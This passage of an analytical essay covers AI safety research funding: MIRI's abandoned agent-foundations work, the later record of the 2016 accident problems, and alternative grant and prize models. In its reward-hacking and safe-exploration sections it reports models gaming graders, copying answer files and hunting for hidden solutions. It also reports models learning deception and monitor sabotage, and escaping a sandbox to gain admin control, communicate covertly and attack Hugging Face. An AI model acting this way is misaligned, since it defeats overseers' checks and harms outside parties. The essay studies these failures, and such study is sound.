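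In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to a new program that involved much more engineering, and kept most of it secret. The program aimed to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without the usual methods of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline.

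This was not a judgment on agent foundations, which a smaller team continued to study. MIRI highlighted two of its results from 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without first assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world, like the one between a person and the video game they are playing. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Ordinary probability theory works badly in that case because it assigns all of the probability to the possibilities considered.

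By January 2024, MIRI had given up on solving the problem in time. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field, "including at MIRI", had not made much progress relative to what was needed, and was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now concentrate on persuading governments to halt the development of AI more intelligent than people.

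That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the researchers a different focus or keeping them as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision and the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

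In comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien defended the work. Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Sabien thought a larger research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. These were personal opinions, and MIRI had hoped for much more than influence on how people discuss agency.

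### Theorems since MIRI stopped

Research on these questions has continued elsewhere. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. For example, two observers might watch thousands of tosses of the same bent coin. Once they know how bent it is, the early tosses don't help them predict the later ones. They could also work out the bend from either half of the tosses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two observers make the same predictions, one can translate a hidden quantity with these two properties into the other's terms.

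This addresses a real difficulty, because people can't ask an AI to protect something unless the AI has a matching concept of it. But people and AI systems don't make the same predictions about everything, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anything like human welfare has the two properties.

Also in 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a model of its surroundings. Someone can recover this model by studying the agent's choices. The proof covers simplified worlds that the agent can observe completely. A method that worked on real systems would help people find out what an AI expects to happen.

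Neither theorem shows how to align a very capable AI, but they are evidence against the strongest form of the defense, that nobody can make any progress on such questions. The second also came from a leading AI company, so this kind of theoretical work can be done outside organizations devoted to it.

### Out of reach, or short of people?

Critics and defenders can agree that the hard problems remain unsolved and still disagree about whether the problems were out of reach or too few people worked on them.

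MIRI says it had only three researchers at the start of 2015 and seven in early 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that all the work on agent foundations up to 2024 came to 100 person-years, and that the problems, if attackable, needed an average of 200 person-years per breakthrough. Even if the problems were attackable, there was then a 61% chance of no breakthrough by 2024. Someone who began with even odds that they were attackable should lower that chance to 38% after seeing no breakthrough.

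If a breakthrough needed only 50 person-years, the lack of one would be much stronger evidence, and the chance would fall from 50% to 12%. So the record is evidence against the view that a few talented people would solve these problems quickly, but it is little evidence about whether several hundred people could.

A lack of money didn't always cause the shortage of people. In 2017, Dewey understood that MIRI could expand its theoretical work if it had more funds. But MIRI had already won a $75,000 grant for a joint project with Stuart Russell on AI that accepts correction, and canceled the project because it couldn't fill the postdoctoral position in time. MIRI's researchers lost hope when they were better funded than ever. In 2020, MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, and Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million.

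A demand for papers doesn't explain that loss of hope either. MIRI kept most of its work secret after 2017, and even before that, Soares counted the time its researchers had spent writing up results among their main mistakes of 2016. MIRI was probably as free of the incentives Yudkowsky describes as any group, but its leaders still concluded that they could not succeed in the time available.

Critics can answer that the money came too late. Researchers take years to train, and a funder who had started paying for their training in 2015 might have had a few dozen by 2020. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether enough suitable people existed or whether they would have done better than MIRI.

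The views of MIRI's leaders are awkward for both sides. According to a footnote in the 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not try to align AI until it finds a way to make people more intelligent. In terms of the search, they think *a* is too small for any ordinary searcher, and they hope to get more than ten hours by trying to halt AI development. If they are right, funding more conceptual research in 2015 would probably not have solved the problem. But they also don't think the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

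One MIRI staff member did not accept the change of plan, and argued in another footnote to the update that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more experiments, as well as theory that would help regulators, such as work on how to measure whether a system is safe.

### Feedback from arguments

Some theorists say that conceptual research does have good feedback, but that people don't make the effort to get it. One researcher can propose a way to make an AI safe, and another can look for a case in which it would fail. Once they find one, they ask what other proposals would fail for the same reason. They can also try to prove that no solution exists, and then look for the hole in that proof.

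For example, each proposal for stopping the office robot from breaking things failed in a case that somebody found by thinking, such as the heavy box, without building a robot, and each failure narrowed the search for a solution.

On this view, the hard problems are hard because researchers lack concepts rather than feedback. Euclid could not have begun to work on algebraic topology, a modern branch of mathematics that uses algebra to study shapes, because he lacked the concepts he needed to ask its questions. He did not lack feedback, since he could check a proof as well as anyone. If AI alignment is like this, a is low because the concepts are missing, and looking for them is the only way to raise it.

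The argument is a good reply to people who think that only experiments can show a researcher to be wrong, but it is less helpful to funders. A counterexample rules out a proposal, but surviving all known counterexamples doesn't show that a proposal would work or that its subject matters. The method also relies on people trying hard to refute their own ideas. One researcher who accepted much of the argument suspected that some extremely bright people are 100 or 1,000 times better than others at resisting the temptation to believe what they already think, in which case a funder would need to identify those people.

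Another objection, in the spirit of Hamming, is practical. If almost nobody can do honest work when no outside event will ever prove them wrong, then problems without such a check are a poor choice for most people, however important the problems are. Researchers may even find these problems comfortable, because they can work on them for years without visibly failing. This is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's account, in which people flinch from the hard problems and find comfort in the easy ones, though each account could be true of different people.

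### When proofs are cheap

In 2026, AI systems began to solve many open mathematical problems, including famous ones, often with proofs that a computer could check. Much of agent foundations is mathematics, so one might expect AI systems to solve its problems next.

However, the famous problems had exact statements, so mathematicians agreed, sometimes for more than a century, on what would count as a solution. In agent foundations, most of the work is finding the exact statement. It would be easy to design a decision procedure that takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, and an AI could quickly prove that it does. But no proof would show that the procedure has the right account of what would have happened if it had taken the $5, because researchers haven't agreed on what the right account must satisfy.

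Logical induction shows the same division of labor. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that their algorithm meets a standard of good reasoning about mathematics. Somebody first had to think of that standard, which treats probabilities as market prices that no simple trader should be able to exploit. An AI in 2026 might have found the proof in an afternoon if given the standard.

Faster proofs help researchers less when they spend more of their time choosing what to prove. If choosing takes four fifths of their time, they would work only 1.25 times as fast even if proofs took no time. If it takes half, they would work twice as fast.

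These figures are probably too low, because proofs also help people choose definitions. A researcher with a new definition of good reasoning can ask an AI what follows from it and whether any of the consequences are absurd. Someone who used to test one definition in a year might test dozens in a month. This much faster feedback from counterexamples could raise *a* considerably for problems that people can at least put into mathematical form.

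It also makes conceptual research harder to judge by its output. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers estimated how long it would take someone else to derive MIRI's results. That measure was already doubtful, and it is nearly useless when a machine can derive them overnight. Counting theorems would not help either, because there would soon be more than anyone could read. Gaps in a proof, like those a reviewer found in 2016, would matter less because a computer can check the proof. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the result matters for safety, the question on which they and MIRI disagreed most.

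AI's ability to produce proofs easily also changes what a funder in 2015 would have gained by paying for theory, although nobody could have known it then. A theorem that took MIRI's researchers a year could mostly have waited for AI to prove it, but the definitions could not have waited in the same way, because an AI can't prove a statement that nobody has thought of. In hindsight, the best use of the money would have been to pay people to work out what needed proving, the part of the research that produces the least to show at the end of a year.

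## What became of the accident problems

Claim (c) holds only if the neglected problems mattered more than the funded ones, and critics usually add that the funded ones were easy. Nobody could check this in 2015. Amodei and colleagues listed their five accident problems ten years ago, and there is now a record of what happened to each.

### Reward hacking

The early examples of reward hacking were mostly curiosities. A program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A simulated claw meant to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the person judging its performance. Rogero (2026) describes both cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI.

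Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become a bigger problem. They thought a program might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, which could explain why so few people had studied the problem by 2016.

By 2025, commercial AI models were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast version of a program. o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already computed. The code also stopped the scoring program from measuring its real running time, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

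Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, o3 could identify what its users wanted. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran it 20 times with each of several instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original wording, in 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat," and in 19 when METR asked it to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. o3 cheated unusually often on this task. Across a larger set of software tasks, METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs.

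*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models from four companies. Each model worked in a sealed-off computing environment on realistic jobs that offered shortcuts. One job was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 looked around the folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two steps.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
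|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, where an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Training seems to matter too. The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but the company trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by trial and error. Thaman treats the comparison between them as strong evidence that trial-and-error training encourages cheating, but not as proof, because the rest of their training also differed.

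Newer models still have the problem. According to Rogero, in June 2026 the company that makes the coding tool Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. To keep the models from copying the answers, it blocked the internet and deleted every trace of the later versions that contained them. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history, then its raw storage, then the whole disk. Some of the commands they used, such as listing the installed libraries, also have innocent uses, so it is not always clear whether a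 model was trying to cheat.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones. They could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks, which would fit Thaman's results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that cheating rises with difficulty for most of the five recent models it tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that cheating rates from these tests cannot be combined into one overall rate because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat.

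The most worrying result is that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks during the kind of training it uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

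Deceptive good behavior is on Yudkowsky's list of hard problems. Here it grew out of an accident problem, in a system researchers could experiment on.

The available fixes solve only part of the problem. In Thaman's tests, better-protected grading cut cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% without making the models noticeably less successful. Punishing models when a monitor catches them cheating is riskier. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't see, and OpenAI has observed models learning to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

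Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. When the model then cheats, it isn't learning to disobey. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and some have found gaps in the method.

### From an hour of human judgment to chatbots

Scalable oversight was originally a problem about the cost of human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Paul Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on something so expensive.

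*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could learn what people want from little human feedback. People watched pairs of short clips of the program's behavior and chose the one they preferred. The system learned from these choices to predict what people would like, and the program trained on the predictions. It learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of its behavior, and it learned some complex new behaviors from about an hour of human time.

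Amodei and Christiano, who had both worked on the 2016 list, were among the authors. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano writes that he wanted to apply the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. An early prototype in 2017 didn't look promising enough to expand, but a larger team at OpenAI completed a version in 2019, and others later adapted it for commercial products. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used it.

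Research on one of the five problems on the 2016 list led, in about six years, to part of the standard method for training chatbots. Early safety funding had some connection to this research through Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, but it is unclear how much difference the money made.

### Did learning from human feedback mainly speed up AI?

This success is also the critics' best example of safety research that may have done harm. If the method made chatbots useful enough to sell, it may have attracted money to AI and left less time to solve the hard problems.

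Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. That would bring powerful AI a few days closer. He thought developers could have gotten similar results in other ways, such as training models to imitate good conversations, and that somebody would soon have used human feedback anyway.

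A commenter on Christiano's essay found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited human feedback with most of its success. Christiano found the figure implausible at first, but then learned that the commenter was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. He was probably happy to accept that, and estimated that the increase would bring human-level AI closer by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

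The commenter thought the money ChatGPT attracted would advance general AI perhaps three to five times as much as the average dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by this gives three to ten weeks. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, an effect that is easy to miss in a calculation based on investment.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on examples that people had rated highly and the other with full reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

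The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have skipped this training and which they considered too erratic to be a viable product. That would be good evidence, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, as Christiano claimed, the safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, and the work was roughly neutral. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If he brought the method forward by a year, he should get credit for a year of safety research that depended on it and blame for whatever a year of better chatbots did to speed up AI.

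He thought the benefits were larger, because researchers can't study how a method fails until somebody has built it, and because more ambitious proposals such as debate use the same ingredients. He also expected most effective safety work to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, so a few weeks in 2018, when few people were working on safety, were worth less than the same amount of time later.

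Christiano's estimates from early 2023 are hard to test. They are small partly because he compares his own work with that of the whole AI industry, and the same comparison would defend almost anyone in it. But the commenter's highest estimate is a couple of months, which someone who thinks human feedback was a necessary first step could reasonably accept. Christiano rejected the idea that all progress on the method counts as progress on alignment.

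### Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers

The method reduced the effort needed to train models on human judgment, but it can't make that judgment correct. A model trained to please people may learn to give answers that merely look good. METR calls this a likely counterpart of the cheating on coding tests, except that a person judges the answers instead of a scoring program.

Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for the harder problem of supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition was common by 2022, and it is close to what critics call a hard problem.

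Progress here has been much slower. Debate, the method Bob studied in Wentworth's example, could help if people find it easier to judge the two sides' arguments than the original question. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. Rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning has worked better, mostly in mathematics and programming, where somebody can check the steps. According to the review, it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents in commercial use.

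*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, but success became less likely in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, though companies may use one without publishing it. Ten years after the problem made the list, the industry has a standard way to handle the part that was too expensive, but the part that may be too difficult is still mostly a research topic.

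### Adversarial examples

Rogero gives a medical example of distributional shift. Researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the models learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They did much worse on scans from elsewhere. (Rogero counts this as reward hacking, which shows how much the five problems overlap.)

The most studied version is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered to cause a mistake. In a typical experiment, the attacker can change the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted that such changes could often reduce a system with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

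Adversarial robustness in image classification is very well suited to a funder who wants visible output, because the attacker's limits are defined exactly, success is measured as a percentage, and anyone can run the test on a public set of images. Researchers have worked on it intensively for over a decade and produced a very large literature.

The problem remains unsolved. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, describes progress as slow even on this "toy" version. Many published defenses looked strong only because their inventors had not attacked them hard enough. Weak tests make a defense look better and easier to publish, so the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of defenses that work.

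They think the situation has become worse with large language models, where the usual attack is a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. They give three main reasons:

- It is harder to say what counts as a successful attack. A picture of a cat is still a cat after a few pixels change, but people disagree about which answers are harmful.
- It is harder to search for attacks. With images, a computer can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. With text, people still find better attacks than automated methods do.
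- It is harder to measure progress. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes too. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later test may not be testing the same system.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objections that the field may look worse only because it has moved from an artificial problem to real ones, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

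This history supports the critics by showing that a field can publish a great deal on a well-defined problem without making matching progress. But it also weakens their case, because the problem was not easy. Safety funders weren't responsible for the field, since people were already studying how to fool spam filters in 2004.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding choose narrow, formal questions rather than turn to vaguer ones, because a field that can't make progress on narrow questions has little hope with broader ones. By that reasoning, the slow progress on adversarial examples is a bad sign for conceptual research too.

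### Safety scores that rise with capability

Another reason to study adversarial examples, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, was that a system could become more accurate without becoming harder to fool. Robustness therefore measured something that ordinary AI progress didn't provide. Funders would like this to be true of all safety research, because they gain little by paying for improvements that will happen anyway.

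In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also score higher on popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and common sense. This score accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models' results on those tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the capability ranking agreed with each safety ranking.

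| Benchmark for alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. By this measure, MT-Bench was as much a test of general ability as the tests designed for that purpose. A company could improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

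The result applies particularly to learning from human feedback, because these benchmarks measure whether people like a model's answers, and people like intelligent answers. It doesn't show that the models were unsafe or that the scores were meaningless. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a useless test could have one too.

The same method gives a different result for reward hacking. Across Thaman's 13 models, there is almost no relation between how many tasks a model solved and how often it cheated (the rank correlation is about 0.06). Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and never cheated on the standard versions, while o3 solved almost as many and cheated in 11.8% of runs. This is a rough check, because it measures capability by success on the same tasks and covers few models.

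Other results are mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third in which more capable models cheated less. So greater capability doesn't reliably fix reward hacking, and research on the problem can add something that ordinary progress would not.

### Side effects

Early research on side effects used very small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a test from the AI Safety Gridworlds collection in which a program had to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings.

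Amodei and colleagues had also suggested penalizing a robot for gaining the power to do damage, such as by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never used that power. They saw that simple versions would fail. A robot that loses points for being able to break a vase might smash it immediately so that it no longer has the option.

A later method, Attainable Utility Preservation, avoids that mistake. It gives the program a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that improves or worsens the program's ability to achieve them. Smashing the vase changes what the program could do with a vase, so the method penalizes that too.

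Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted this idea for language-model agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer. Several overseers, such as smaller models, score each action the agent might take. They also score a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. If U(a) is how useful the agent thinks action a is, and D(a) is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a and for the cautious alternative, the system picks the action with the highest value of

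U(a) − λ × D(a)

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose an agent can fix a bug with a small change or by rewriting the whole program. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Action | U | D | Value if λ = 0 | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Rewrite | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | −28 |

With no caution, the agent rewrites the program; with moderate caution, it makes the small change; and with extreme caution, it does nothing. The system adjusts the level of caution, λ, as it goes. If the user will accept harm from 5% of actions, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions at about 5% or below.

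Overman and Bayati tested this on programming tasks and text-based games. Weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm, and the failure rates were close to the chosen targets. So the gridworld research did lead to later work. However, the system can adjust λ only if somebody finds out afterward whether an action was harmful, and a critic would say that people won't be able to do this with a much more capable AI.

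Most current products use simpler protection. As Gui describes, coding agents commonly run with limited permissions and ask the user before doing anything outside them. Part of the original problem has also become easier. In 2016, nobody could list everything a robot shouldn't break, but modern language models have learned from their training text that objects like vases shouldn't be broken. The remaining difficulty is getting them to act on that knowledge, which the early gridworlds didn't test.

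### Safe exploration

In the 2016 version of this problem, a robot might damage something while trying new behavior. Amodei and colleagues noted that the problem already had a sizable literature, and in 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for studying it. This work has no obvious direct descendant in how companies train language models today. They mostly let a model try things in a sandbox, where its mistakes shouldn't matter.

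This works as long as the sandbox contains the models. In 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company took away their access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterward they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests.

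That is a failure of safe exploration, and a much larger one than a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Better algorithms for cautious robots would probably not have prevented it. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring might have, but those belong more to computer security than to the academic research published on safe exploration. The danger has grown, although that original line of research has largely faded.

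### Important for which systems?

Most of the problems on this list are not easy. Reward hacking and scalable oversight are now central to building AI, and neither is solved. Robustness to adversarial examples remained hard despite years of published research. The early research on side effects and safe exploration had the least influence on current products, so it comes closest to what critics mean by working under the streetlight.

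In 2016, Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on distributional shift and safe exploration, less on oversight, and little on reward hacking and side effects. A researcher who only wanted a topic that was easy to publish on would probably not have started with reward hacking, which turned out to matter most of the five.

Critics can accept all this and still say that a problem's importance for current models doesn't show that it will matter for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Today's cheating is easy to notice because, as METR observed, models often describe what they are doing and the resulting programs fail in obvious ways. A far more capable system might cheat in ways nobody could recognize, and a fix that depends on catching the cheating would then stop working. METR shares some of this worry, and warned that if the obvious cheating disappeared,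 people should check more carefully before believing that the problem was gone.

Christiano answers that this depends on when the failures begin. He thinks most arguments against learning from human feedback apply only to AI beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. If simple methods can align AI that is modestly more capable than people, that AI could help align more capable systems. He considers it plausible that AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions, but thinks existing arguments can't justify 90% confidence in this rather than 50%. Yudkowsky expects the methods to fail sooner and expects no second chance after they do. Evidence from today's models can narrow this disagreement but can't settle it.

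Critics can also reply, without appealing to superintelligence, that companies would have worked on reward hacking whether or not a charity paid for it, because a coding assistant that fakes its test results is a bad product. An important problem can be a poor use of a funder's money if someone richer is about to take it up. This is a good argument against paying for such work in 2026. It is weaker for 2015, when companies had no such products to fix and most researchers doubted that training on human judgment was practical. METR has also found the same cheating in models from several developers, so commercial motives haven't been enough to solve the problem.

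## Ways to fund research without requiring visible output

Some funders have tried ways to choose research that don't require visible output: long grants to individual scientists, prizes for ideas, calls for work on neglected subjects, and leaving the choice to someone they trust. These alternatives make the demand for visible output harder to excuse.

### Long grants to people

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. The NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong data in time. He did, and the reviewers who renewed his grant in 1984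 wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested whether a funder can encourage risky research like this. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity whose funding terms differ from those of a standard NIH grant.

| | Standard NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
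|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 to 5 years | 5 years, typically renewed at least once |
| What it pays for | A particular project | A scientist, who can change projects |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If not renewed | The money stops | Two more years of reduced support |

Scientists who want the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to renew their appointment submit only their five best papers from the past five years. They publish an average of 29 in the first five years, but because of the limit, a long list doesn't help them.

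The Howard Hughes Medical Institute eventually judges people by results. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. The number of papers a scientist had published made no clear difference to the first decision, but it did to the second. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, delaying the demand for output in this way kept many more people on the hard problem.

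Howard Hughes picks outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average ones would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists it appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. They used each person's record to estimate their chance of being appointed, and gave more weight to prize winners who closely resembled the appointed scientists. A prize winner with an 80% chance counted 16 times as much as one with a 20% chance. They left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group. Then they compared how much each group's output had changed since the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

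Howard Hughes appointments increased the number of papers scientists published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The appointed scientists also moved further from their earlier topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

These gains appeared only after four or five years. For the first three, the two groups published at about the same rate. FLI's 2015 grants lasted three years at most, and a funder who tried the Howard Hughes model for that long would have concluded that it made no difference.

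The appointed scientists also published about a third more "flops", papers less cited than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scientists took more risks, since a charity that merely picked rising stars should not cause more failures. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the scientists also published more papers overall. In the estimates that allow a direct comparison, total papers rose by about a quarter and flops by 31% to 37%, so flops became only slightly more common per paper.

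Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the selection panel was good at spotting people on the verge of a breakthrough. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants. The reviews take a lot of elite scientists' time, so the model might not work as well on a larger scale. Because the study measures success by citations, it can't show whether long grants help research that few people cite.

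A funder could have copied this model in 2015, more than 20 years after these appointments. The $7 million that FLI divided among 37 teams would have supported 14 people for five years at $100,000 a year each. The difficulty would have been choosing them, because Howard Hughes looked for scientists who had already published an important paper without their mentors, and few people working on the hard problems had anything comparable. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to Stuart Russell's center in 2016 came fairly close to the model, and Russell was already eminent.

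### Prizes for ideas

A prize lets a funder wait until an idea exists before paying for it. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem Alice and Carol start on in Wentworth's examples. Entrants proposed a method, and ARC looked for a case in which it would fail. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, new entries also had to deal with every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC kept the final decision to itself because it could not make the rules fully precise.

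ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. That is less than FLI's largest project grant in 2015, although the total excludes the time ARC's researchers spent judging. Nobody needed a research plan or publications to win. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not been on its board. So a leader of AI safety's largest funder could do conceptual work that specialists thought deserved a prize.

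The contest did not solve the problem. ARC went on to study how to justify estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. It called this an open problem central to its approach. Jacob Hilton, an early winner, later worked with Gabriel Wu on estimating the probability of AI behavior too rare to appear in testing. In 2025, Open Philanthropy named estimating such probabilities one of its favorite topics for theorists. Hilton might well have done the work without the prize.

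The average entry earned about $1,400, so a contest like this can't replace a salary. It suits people who already have an income and an idea they can develop in a few weeks. Someone like Alice, who spends months learning why every approach fails, would have no proposal to enter. ARC could also run the contest only because it had already done much of the conceptual work and stated the problem clearly enough for people to find counterexamples.

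An earlier contest was open to any good work on alignment, and interest faded. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organizers blamed the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, now pays for ideas separately from their execution. It offers $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for shorter ideas, then helps look for someone to lead the project. This helps people who see what needs doing but don't want to run an organization. This kind of funding would help less in agent foundations, where developing the idea is most of the work.

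A prize requires a problem with an agreed way to show that an answer fails, and at least one such problem existed in 2015. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an AI that doesn't care about its off switch had failed in a way other researchers could describe, so a funder could have offered a prize for a better one.

### Reserving money for neglected subjects

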